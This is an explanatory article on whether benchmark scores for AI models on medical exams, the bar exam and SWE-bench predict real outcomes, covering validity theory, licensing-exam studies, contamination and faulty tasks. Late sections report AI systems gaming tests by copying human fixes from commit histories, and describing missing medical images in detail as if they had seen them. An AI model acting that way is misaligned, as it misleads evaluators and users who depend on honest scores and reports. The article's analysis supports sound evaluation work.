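# How well benchmark scores predict real-world outcomes in medicine, law and software

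## What is being compared: scores and outcomes

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare systems. Some benchmarks consist of questions from the licensing exams for doctors and lawyers. Others consist of tasks from everyday work, such as fixing a bug in a program. Most of the systems tested today are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text and code. The score is usually a percentage. The outcome is what happens to patients, clients, courts, code or users once the system is in use.

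Some people treat a high benchmark score as a sign that a system is ready for use, while others treat it as a warning. After OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in March 2023, Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) presented the result as proof that a program can do complex legal work at least as well as people. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), by contrast, counted the ability to finish software tasks unaided towards a "medium" rating for the risk that a model acts autonomously. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU AI Act also refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of the riskier models have heavier obligations.

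### Three tests

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) gathered them from real and mock exams that were free to read online. The English part, which follows the US exam, has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. One question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days and had unprotected sex on a recent trip. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The question asks for the most likely cause, and the correct answer is chlamydia, with lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis as the other choices.

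Guessing earns 25% on MedQA's four-option questions, and the best program Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 scored 36.7%. A MedQA score is not equivalent to a licensing exam score, because the set mixes real exam questions with practice ones and its makers deleted one wrong option from each US question, which makes guessing a little easier.

Most US states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) coordinates. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, describes its three parts: 200 multiple-choice questions over six hours, six essays over three hours, and two practical tasks, also over three hours, which candidates complete using only the documents provided. The multiple-choice part counts for half of the 400 points, the essays for 30% and the practical tasks for 20%. Each state marks the written answers and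 sets its own pass mark.

In a sample item from NCBE's *MBE Sample Test Questions* (2016), a man sues a railroad after a train hit his car at an unguarded crossing. They dispute whether the train sounded its whistle. A neighbour of 15 years was absent that day, but will testify that the train always whistles when she is at home. Her testimony is admissible as evidence of a routine practice. A tempting wrong option is that it is inadmissible because she has no personal knowledge of the accident.

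NCBE is now replacing the version of the exam that GPT-4 took. According to NCBE's *California and Montana to Administer NextGen UBE in 2028* (2026), the new version tests client counselling and negotiation as well as legal doctrine, and ten jurisdictions were due to hold its first sitting in late July 2026. NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner, reports that the last sitting of the old version will be in February 2028.

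SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Users report a fault or ask for a feature in an "issue", and a programmer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects and kept those that resolved an issue and came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, on average 438,000 lines, and must edit the code to resolve the issue. An automated grader then runs tests that the model never sees. Some check that the issue is resolved and others that nothing else has broken. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

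Many of those tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them. It ruled out 68.3% based on their reviews, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests rejected correct solutions, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified. In one of them, a user of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, reports that the function kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test calls the function with that input and checks that it returns the right expression.

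Scores on this test depend not only on the model but also on the version of the test and the scaffold, the software that finds the relevant files and gives them to the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. On a third version, SWE-bench Lite, the older GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the tasks depending on its scaffold, a difference of about tenfold.

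### From an exam question to a recorded outcome

Evidence about a system can come from four stages between testing and real-world effects: exam questions, realistic tasks, supervised use by a professional, and routine use with recorded results. Different problems can arise at each stage.

Exam questions present facts that are already sorted, and each has one correct answer. A model may give that answer only because its training data contained the question. Researchers call this contamination.

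A realistic task gives the system a whole job and the materials a professional would have, such as a patient's file or a codebase. Such tasks are harder to mark, and work that a professional would reject can still pass. The evaluation organisation METR examined this problem by asking software maintainers whether they would merge AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

In supervised use, a doctor, lawyer or programmer consults the system and stays responsible for the decision. The result therefore depends on both the professional and the system. The professional can reject a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one. Supervision can also raise results above the benchmark score, since a lawyer who checks every citation removes errors the model made.

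In routine use, researchers can finally record what happened to the patient, the case or the code, as they did in a trial of a language model in Kenyan clinics. Even a better decision may not change the outcome if the pharmacy is out of the drug or the patient never comes back. For the same reason, an improvement in a process measure, such as the quality of a doctor's notes, does not guarantee better health.

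MedQA and part of the bar exam consist of multiple-choice exam questions. The bar exam's practical tasks and SWE-bench Verified are closer to real work. None of the three tests involves a supervisor or a live client.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) expresses inference from a score as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only when combined with some assumptions *A*. The simplest inference is from the test questions to new questions of the same kind. Three assumptions are enough to support it: the test questions were not used in building the model, they are independent draws from one source, and there are many of them. An inference from exam questions to a clinic needs these assumptions and more, because the clinic's problems come from a different source.

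### Level, rank and change

"The benchmark predicts performance" can mean three things. A level prediction is that a system's success rate in use will match its score. A rank prediction is that the system with the higher score will do better in use. A change prediction is that a rise in scores will bring a corresponding rise in real benefit or harm.

Take two invented models that suggest diagnoses, and suppose that someone later establishes how often each was right with actual patients.

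| | Benchmark score | Correct in use |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 62% |
| Model B | 80% | 55% |
| Model B after an update | 92% | 56% |

At first, the benchmark predicts level badly, overstating both models' accuracy in use by at least 25 points. It ranks them correctly, since A has the higher score and is the better model. Then B's developer releases an update that raises its score by 12 points but its accuracy in use by only one point, so the benchmark fails to predict change. The ranking is now wrong too, because B leads on the benchmark but still trails A with patients. A benchmark that ranked last year's models correctly may therefore misrank this year's models.

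Different decisions depend on different predictions. A hospital choosing between two products mostly needs scores to rank them correctly. A regulator deciding whether a product is safe enough needs scores to predict the level of performance, because even the highest-ranked product on the market may be poor. Anyone who reads a jump in scores as a jump in usefulness or danger assumes that changes in scores predict changes in outcomes. Predicting the level also requires the score and the outcome to be in the same units. A MedQA percentage can be compared with a share of correct diagnoses, but hardly with a death rate.

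The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded that such gains no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software work and increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting the score. OpenAI audited the tasks and probed models for memorised answers, but it did not measure how useful successive models were to programmers. Its findings are a strong reason to distrust the six-point rise, but they do not show how much the models actually improved.

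### Predictive and construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier with tests of people, and the vocabulary comes from them. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that researchers study predictive validity by giving people a test, later measuring the outcome they care about in the same people, and computing the correlation. The content of the test need not matter in itself. In their example, an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

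Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability or trait it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no further interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations are possible. For example, it might measure academic ambition, in which case a threat to the students' finances should produce a different pattern of sweating. The investigator has to gather more evidence until the other explanations look implausible.

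They also recognised why people use constructs. A counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in a situation where nobody has measured its correlation with test scores, and so must reason from a general trait. Much of the argument about AI works the same way. Where nobody has tracked a model's real-world outcomes, its advocates infer "medical knowledge" or "legal competence" from an exam score, then infer performance in the clinic or the court from that, and both inferences need support.

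In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick argued that validity depends on how people interpret and use a score, and is not a property of the test itself. A MedQA score could be good evidence that a model can answer textbook questions but poor evidence that it can safely decide who needs an ambulance. Messick named two main threats to validity. A test can be too narrow and miss part of the ability, as a law exam does if it leaves out dealing with clients. Or something irrelevant can affect the score, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, or when a model has seen the benchmark questions in training, which is called contamination.

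A correlation between benchmark scores and later results mainly measures whether the models that score higher also do better in use. If every model did exactly 30 points worse in use than on the benchmark, the correlation would be perfect, even though every score would be 30 points too high as a prediction. Correlation is also less informative when the scores vary little, as when the leading models are all within two or three points of one another.

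### Reading the trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to receive something, such as care from a doctor with an AI assistant, or to go without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways the researchers don't know about, so a difference in results beyond what luck would produce can be attributed to the assistant. If doctors chose for themselves whether to use the assistant, the keenest might adopt it first, and their patients might have done better anyway.

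Sometimes researchers randomise whole clinics or wards (cluster randomisation). A doctor who learns something from the assistant will use it with later patients, which would blur a comparison between patients of the same doctor. Cluster randomisation makes results less precise, because patients at one clinic resemble each other. With *m* patients per clinic, and a share *ρ* of the variation in results lying between clinics, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If *ρ* is only 0.01, 20,000 patients split evenly among twenty clinics provide about as much information as 1,820 independent patients.

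A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample. The method used to compute a 95% interval would capture the true value 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. A model that gets 90% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions right has an interval of roughly 88% to 92%. A score of 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has an interval of about 76.5% to 83.5%, which is wide enough to make many gaps between rival models hard to interpret. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from which questions were sampled and don't account for differences between the test and work in a clinic.

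Medical studies often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. If 10% of patients fare badly without an assistant and 8% with one, the odds are 10/90 and 8/92, and dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of 0.78. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so an interval from 0.6 to 1.1 is consistent with either a sizeable benefit or a slight harm. For common events, the odds ratio makes the change in risk look larger than it is. A fall from 50% to 40% cuts the risk by a fifth but gives an odds ratio of 0.67.

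Rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in use, the correlation is 0.8. But shuffling five models at random gives 0.8 or more about one time in fifteen.

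## What licensing exams show about people and about AI

Researchers have tracked doctors and lawyers in practice to see whether their licensing exam scores predicted anything about their work. In most cases the scores did, though weakly. The link is less certain for AI models tested on the same exams.

### Doctors' scores and their patients

Doctors in the US must pass the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, compared doctors' scores on the Step 2 Clinical Knowledge exam with their patients' deaths in hospital. The study covered 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure, under 2,525 doctors who had trained abroad. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for differences between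 doctors and between hospitals, each extra point was associated with 0.2% lower mortality (95% interval 0.1% to 0.4%). Scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, and a doctor who scored 20 points higher than another had about 4% lower mortality, or about 96 deaths for every 100 among the same number of similar patients under the lower-scoring doctor.

*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link in newer data from the same state, covering 150,907 patients and 1,744 doctors. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.94, 0.89 to 0.99). About 2.7% of the patients died, so the difference is roughly 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Differences between doctors accounted for only 5% of the variation in the risk of death, compared with 12%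 for differences between hospitals, so any exam of doctors could predict only a little of that variation. Abulela and colleagues did this work within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam and so has an interest in the result.

High scorers may get jobs at better hospitals, so Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) compared doctors within the same hospital in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 stays by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Doctors who scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine certification exam had 8.0% fewer patient deaths within seven days than those in the bottom quarter (3.1% to 13.0%), or about three fewer per 1,000 stays. At 30 days, the difference was 3.5%.

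The ratings that supervisors gave these doctors at the end of their training did not predict patient deaths in the study by Gray and colleagues. Patients of the highly rated doctors had 2.7% higher mortality, a difference well within chance. Exam scores therefore predicted deaths better than ratings from people who had watched the doctors work. ABIM, the board that sets the certification exam, later found the same 8% gap with a newer quarterly test. But it compared scores from 2022 and 2023 with outcomes for patients treated in the two years before, so the result doesn't show that scores on the newer test predict later outcomes.

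None of these studies shows that knowledge itself saved the patients, because nobody can assign exam scores to doctors at random. Diligence or general ability could explain part of the difference. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, which links exam results to disciplinary records, notes that Norcini and colleagues imply a causal link without discussing it directly.

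How well an exam predicts outcomes also depends on the type of question. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, the regulator had upheld at least one complaint against 17.1% of them. For each part of the licensing exams, the table gives the relative rate of complaints for a doctor who scored two standard deviations lower on that part. A rate of 1 means no difference.

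| Part of the exams | Any upheld complaint | Upheld complaint about quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 1.25 (1.03–1.50) | 1.29 (0.92–1.80) |
| Clinical decision-making | 1.51 (1.25–1.84) | 1.77 (1.25–2.56) |
| Communication with patients | 1.38 (1.18–1.62) | 1.38 (1.03–1.86) |
| History-taking and physical examination | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) | 1.00 (0.74–1.35) |
| Problem-solving | 1.02 (0.88–1.19) | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) |

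The multiple-choice part had about 450 questions and was similar to MedQA. The decision-making part had only 36 to 40 cases and focused on the points in each case where doctors tend to make errors that harm patients. Candidates wrote in an answer or picked from a menu. This part ranked candidates much less consistently than the multiple-choice part, but it predicted complaints better. The intervals overlap, so some of its advantage could be due to chance. Even so, the result is evidence against judging an exam only by its length and consistency.

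### Bar scores, discipline and ratings of lawyers

Law has no obvious counterpart to patient deaths, so most researchers have used public discipline instead. Such discipline is rare. In 2019, authorities disciplined about 0.25% of US lawyers.

Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, collected the public records of 240,707 California lawyers. They had no individual bar scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical admissions test results at that lawyer's school. In their model, a lawyer who just reached California's pass mark of 1440 out of 2000 had an 8.8% chance of discipline over 35 years, compared with 3.7% for a typical first-time passer. They projected a 19% chance for someone admitted with a score of 1330, a pass mark that some law school deans had proposed.

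Because the scores are averages for whole schools, the model's results may reflect other differences between their graduates. For example, graduates of less selective schools may more often work alone for individual clients, which draws more complaints. Anderson and Muller therefore also made a comparison that did not use estimated scores. Most lawyers admitted in December passed the July exam on their first attempt, while more than half of those admitted in June had taken it before. After 35 years, 4.7% of the December group and 9.1% of the June group had been disciplined. This supports a link between exam performance and discipline, though Anderson and Muller do not claim that low scores cause misconduct.

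Kinsler (2017), in *Is Bar Exam Failure a Harbinger of Professional Discipline?*, found a similar pattern in Tennessee. The more attempts a lawyer needed to pass the bar exam, the more likely they were to be disciplined, especially early in their career. Those who passed on the second attempt were twice as likely to be disciplined as those who passed on the first.

Studies of the exam requirement itself found much less. In the 1980s four states began requiring the bar exam for graduates of certain law schools, who had previously been licensed without it. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, used these changes to compare lawyers licensed with and without the exam. The two groups received public sanctions at similar rates for ten years, and the gap was still modest after twenty. *Examining the California Cut Score* (2020) compared up to 48 jurisdictions and found no relationship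 between their pass marks and their rates of complaints, charges or discipline. That comparison is a weak test, because some states discipline lawyers at ten times the rate of others for reasons that may be unrelated to the exam.

Disciplinary records also don't distinguish good lawyers from mediocre ones, so researchers in Nevada asked supervisors, colleagues and judges to rate recently licensed lawyers on 26 skills. Of 1,414 lawyers, 524 took part. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on the bar exam were rated 4% higher by judges, 2% higher by supervisors and no higher by colleagues. The researchers concluded that the exam does not meaningfully predict effectiveness.

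That conclusion seems a little harsh. Bar scores explained at most 12% of the variation in any group's ratings, but that figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which would be respectable for a test meant to predict job performance. However, the lawyers nominated their own raters, and the lawyers who took part may differ from those who declined.

### The people who failed are missing

Studies of working professionals leave out nearly everyone who never passed the licensing exam. If the exam keeps out the people who would have done worst, the remaining scores cover a narrower range and correlate less with performance. Abulela and colleagues give this effect, which psychologists call range restriction, as a reason their result probably understates the true link between scores and performance.

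The standard correction is

*r*ᶜ = *ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

where *r* is the correlation among people at work, *u* is the standard deviation of scores among all candidates divided by the standard deviation among those at work, and *r*ᶜ is the estimated correlation among all candidates.

Written exam scores had a standard deviation of 77.6 among the doctors Tamblyn and colleagues followed and 100 among first-time candidates from Canadian medical schools, so *u* is about 1.29. If the correlation between score and some measure of performance were 0.20 among the practising doctors, the correction would raise it to 0.25. If selection had halved the spread, the correction would raise it to 0.38.

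The formula assumes that exam scores alone decided who got in and that the relationship follows a straight line, with equal scatter, across the whole range. The Canadian data cast doubt on the straight line, because complaints rose as decision-making scores fell from 600 to 450 but showed no systematic trend above or below that range. California's projected 19% has a similar weakness. It applies to people who would have entered practice with a score of 1330, but every lawyer in the data who took the exam in those years had eventually passed with a higher score.

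Even when its assumptions hold, the correction for range restriction only extends a result from people who passed the exam to people who failed it. A language model is a different kind of test-taker, and the correction cannot show that a model's score means the same thing as a person's.

### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

GPT-4's bar exam result shows how easily a comparison between a model and people can go wrong. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. The most common pass mark is 270, so the model passed comfortably. OpenAI also placed it in the top 10% of test takers, which Martínez disputed.

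NCBE publishes no percentiles for the exam. The best-known unofficial source is a set of charts from Illinois, and in the February 2019 chart a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than July takers. The median in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

Martínez then estimated how first-time candidates score, using NCBE's published average for the multiple-choice half and assuming a bell-shaped distribution. To compare GPT-4 with those who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270. The table shows where these estimates place GPT-4 against each group.

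| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

Among those who passed, the paper places GPT-4's score on the whole exam at the 48th percentile in its abstract and the 45th in its results. The 45th fits the other numbers better. If first-time candidates average 287.6 and GPT-4 is at their 62nd percentile, about 30% of them would score below 270. GPT-4 would then beat about 32 of every 70 who passed, or 46%.

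Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the written one, because the marking had not followed the official procedure. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had claimed less than OpenAI did. In their paper, they mainly compared GPT-4's score with the average candidate's, and they mentioned the 90th percentile in a footnote, based on a chart from a recent sitting.

GPT-4 still passed the exam. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement was real and large. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and its weak essays don't show how well current models write. But the problem with its percentile still applies, because the figure depended on the comparison group as much as on the model.

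### Does a score mean the same for a model?

A doctor who passes a licensing exam has also been through medical school and examined patients under supervision. The evidence linking scores to patient deaths comes entirely from such doctors. A model can reach the same score without any of that experience. Martínez adds that the bar exam is closed-book for people but in effect open-book for a model trained on a huge amount of text. Recalling an obscure rule is a sign of months of study only when a person does it.

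This argument holds even though people's exam scores don't closely track every other skill. Among the Canadian doctors, multiple-choice scores correlated only 0.10 with communication scores and 0.21 with scores for history-taking and physical examination, so a high mark on the written paper was poor evidence of a good bedside manner. Patients could expect a basic level of both knowledge and bedside manner because licensing also required clinical training and a separate practical exam. A model that passes the written paper has met only one of these requirements. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman point out in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel a client, investigate facts or negotiate.

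Another difficulty is that nobody knows why the scores predict outcomes in people. Part of Kinsler's explanation for lawyers is that a lack of diligence can lead people both to fail the bar exam and to face discipline. If that is right, the exam partly tests who prepares properly. A model's high score is no evidence of how thorough it will be with a client's case.

GPT-4's bar exam results fit the view that a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another, even when the two usually go together in people. It beat 69% of successful candidates on multiple choice but only 15% on the written half. It also did poorly on some other exams that involve writing, such as a school exam in English literature, where it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. This evidence is only suggestive, because some people also have uneven results and the marking of GPT-4's bar essays was doubtful.

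The main reply is that knowledge itself must matter. A doctor who doesn't know the signs of a heart attack will miss some heart attacks, however diligent or kind. If high scorers lose fewer patients because they recognise dangerous conditions sooner, a model with the same knowledge could also help, provided someone gives it the right information and acts on its advice. The study by Gray and colleagues lends this some support, since the knowledge exam predicted deaths and supervisors' broader ratings did not. But the study cannot separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of other qualities that help people pass exams. For models, researchers can test the links between knowledge and outcomes more directly, by comparing exam scores with results on realistic tasks or by measuring what lawyers achieve with an AI assistant.

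If knowledge is necessary but not sufficient, a buyer or regulator learns more from a low score than from a high one. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 100 models are fit to advise patients, and that 95% of the fit models and 60% of the unfit ones pass an exam. A model that passes has a 40% chance of being fit, up from 30%, while a model that fails has only a 5% chance. As models improve at exams, a pass becomes less informative. If 90% of the unfit models passed, a pass would raise the chance from 30% to only 31%.

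Low scores can also mislead. Martínez found that GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice questions when the prompt included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, so a model may fail because of how testers prompted it. People can also do good work without the knowledge an exam demands. When 16 practising lawyers recognised as "super lawyers" took a mock version of the bar exam's multiple-choice section, none reached a passing score, and those with the longest careers answered fewer questions correctly. They may not have tried very hard because they had nothing at stake, but they had also spent years in jobs where they could look up the law.

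## Leaked questions, faulty tasks and shortcuts

A benchmark score can be inaccurate even as a measure of the ability it is meant to test. Leaked questions, or contamination, raise the score. Faulty tasks lower it if they reject good answers and raise it if they accept bad ones. Shortcuts, which let a model reach the expected answer without doing the expected work, usually raise it.

### How questions leak into training

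Contamination can happen by accident because developers train models on text from across the web. That text includes benchmark files, along with blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that repeat or paraphrase the questions. MedQA's questions and the fixes for SWE-bench's tasks were on the web before either benchmark existed. A developer could also add the questions on purpose to raise a model's leaderboard rank.

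Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data of commercial models, so they look for indirect signs of leaked questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. First they searched the web for 513 of its questions, nine per subject. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions, including five of the nine on anatomy and three of the nine on medical genetics. But a question that is on the web may not be in a model's training data. They also estimated that leaks add about 4 points to scores, but they did not measure this effect directly. They calculated it by multiplying the reported accuracy by the flagged share and a fixed factor of 0.4.

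The study's second method is to hide part of a question and have the model restore it. A model that reproduces the exact wording of a wrong option has probably seen the question, since knowing the subject doesn't reveal how an examiner worded it. The six models did this for 14.2% of questions on average. The study's headline figure of 72.5% is weaker evidence because it also counts options that only half matched and questions where the model filled in one missing word, which a good reader can often guess from the rest of the sentence.

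For the third method, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions in six subjects to describe their key terms indirectly. A law question might describe what a doctrine does instead of naming it. On the roughly 17 law questions, the models' average accuracy fell 19.8 points, from 63.5% to 43.7%. The average drop across all subjects is 7.0 points in one of the paper's tables and 11.5 in another, although both cover the same questions and models.

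Memorised questions could explain the drop in law, but other explanations are possible. Indirect wording can make a question harder for anyone. There are so few questions that the whole drop could come from four that every model answered correctly before the rewording and wrongly after it. GPT-4o's own accuracy did not fall on the questions it had reworded, perhaps because its phrasing suited it better than it suited the other models. There is also little sign that the law questions had leaked more than others, since the web search flagged 12.7% of questions in professional subjects, slightly below the overall rate. The other models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3) are also old by now. The study gives some reason to distrust high scores on public law questions, but it does not justify subtracting 19.8 points from a current model's result.

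The evidence about SWE-bench Verified is more direct. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task across 15 turns. In the cases that looked worst, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and of the programmers' fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

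GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. The model would probably have failed the task without this memorized information. The probes show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but they did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

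### Tasks that reject good answers or accept bad ones

The "edit_only" task was also unfair to any model that had not seen the fix. To find out how common such tasks were, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation detail. One such task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working solution with any other function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description, such as fixes to three bugs when it described only one.

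Those faulty tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best had already reached 80.9%. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI's audit was likely to find mainly faults that lower scores, because it examined tasks that o3 often failed and so left out most of those with tests so lax that a wrong fix would pass.

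When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, it recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also moved its public dashboard to the new test, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* described the test as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. Within eight months, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

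OpenAI then audited the successor in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a parallel review, five experienced engineers examined each suspicious task and identified 249 as broken (34.1% of the benchmark). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so any faults the filter missed were not counted.

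OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it. It released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same week, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

The audit sorted the faults into four main types, which affect scores differently.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the score |
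|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct code fails because it differs in a detail the task never specified | Lowers it |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests enforce a requirement that the model could not reasonably infer | Lowers it |
| Misleading prompt | The description points towards the wrong behaviour, and code that follows it fails | Lowers it |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes | Raises it |

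The engineers chose low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Most of the known faults should therefore lower scores. But those faults can't have made every affected task impossible, because the best models scored 80.3%. A model that solved every sound task and every task with low-coverage tests, but failed all the other broken ones, would score only 75.3% by the engineers' count or 76.7% by the agents'. The best models may have passed some of the other broken tasks by guessing the hidden requirement, remembering the original fix or finding a copy of it, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

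### Correcting a score for broken tasks

If *s* is a model's score, *b* the share of tasks that are broken and *p* the model's pass rate on those broken tasks, then its pass rate on the sound tasks is

(*s* − *bp*) / (1 − *b*).

Correcting a benchmark score for broken tasks requires knowing how the model did on those tasks, as well as how many there are. Suppose a model passes 60 tasks on a benchmark of 100, and 30 of the 100 are broken. If it failed all the broken tasks, it passed 60 of the 70 sound ones, and its corrected score is 86%. If it passed all the broken tasks, it passed only 30 of the sound ones, and its corrected score is 43%.

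Broken tasks can also hide differences between models. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, two models can both score 60% even though one passes 86% of the sound tasks and the other passes 64%. This happens when the first model passes none of the broken tasks and the second passes half of them.

By the same formula, broken tasks cannot account for all of the rise in scores on SWE-bench Pro. With 30% of tasks broken, a model that scores 23.3% has solved at most 33% of the sound tasks, and a model that scores 80.3% has solved at least 72% of them. The pass rate on sound tasks must have risen by at least 38 points, though contamination or copying could still account for part of that increase.

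### Looking up the fix

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories. A commit history records every change to a codebase, so if the copy given to the model includes changes made after the issue was reported, the model can read the human fix.

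Unlike with contamination, the model finds the answer during the test, so testers can prevent this. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history later than the issue and blocks network access. Neither step removes what the model learned in training.

### Medical images that models never saw

In medical benchmarks with images, a model can often take a shortcut by answering from the text alone. If a question describes a heavy smoker who is losing weight and coughing up blood, lung cancer is a good guess even without the X-ray.

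In *MIRAGE*, Asadi (2026) gave leading models questions from general and medical benchmarks without the images. The models still scored very high, and they described the missing images in detail, often reporting signs of disease. In the most extreme case, one of Asadi's own models ranked first on a standard chest X-ray benchmark without access to any X-rays. Scores fell markedly when Asadi told the models to guess without the image, so testers who ask models to guess will underestimate how well they can score without images.

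*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that models can learn to ignore images when the text of training questions nearly determines the answer. On such questions, a model that ignores the image does almost as well as one that uses it, and more examples of the same kind won't change that. The model in effect assumes the most likely image for the question and answers based on that. In tests of five models across ten domains, supplying the image improved accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points, depending on the domain. At least one of the five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of questions, but that figure overstates what any single model could do, since five independent random guesses at a four-option question would include at least one right answer 76% of the time.

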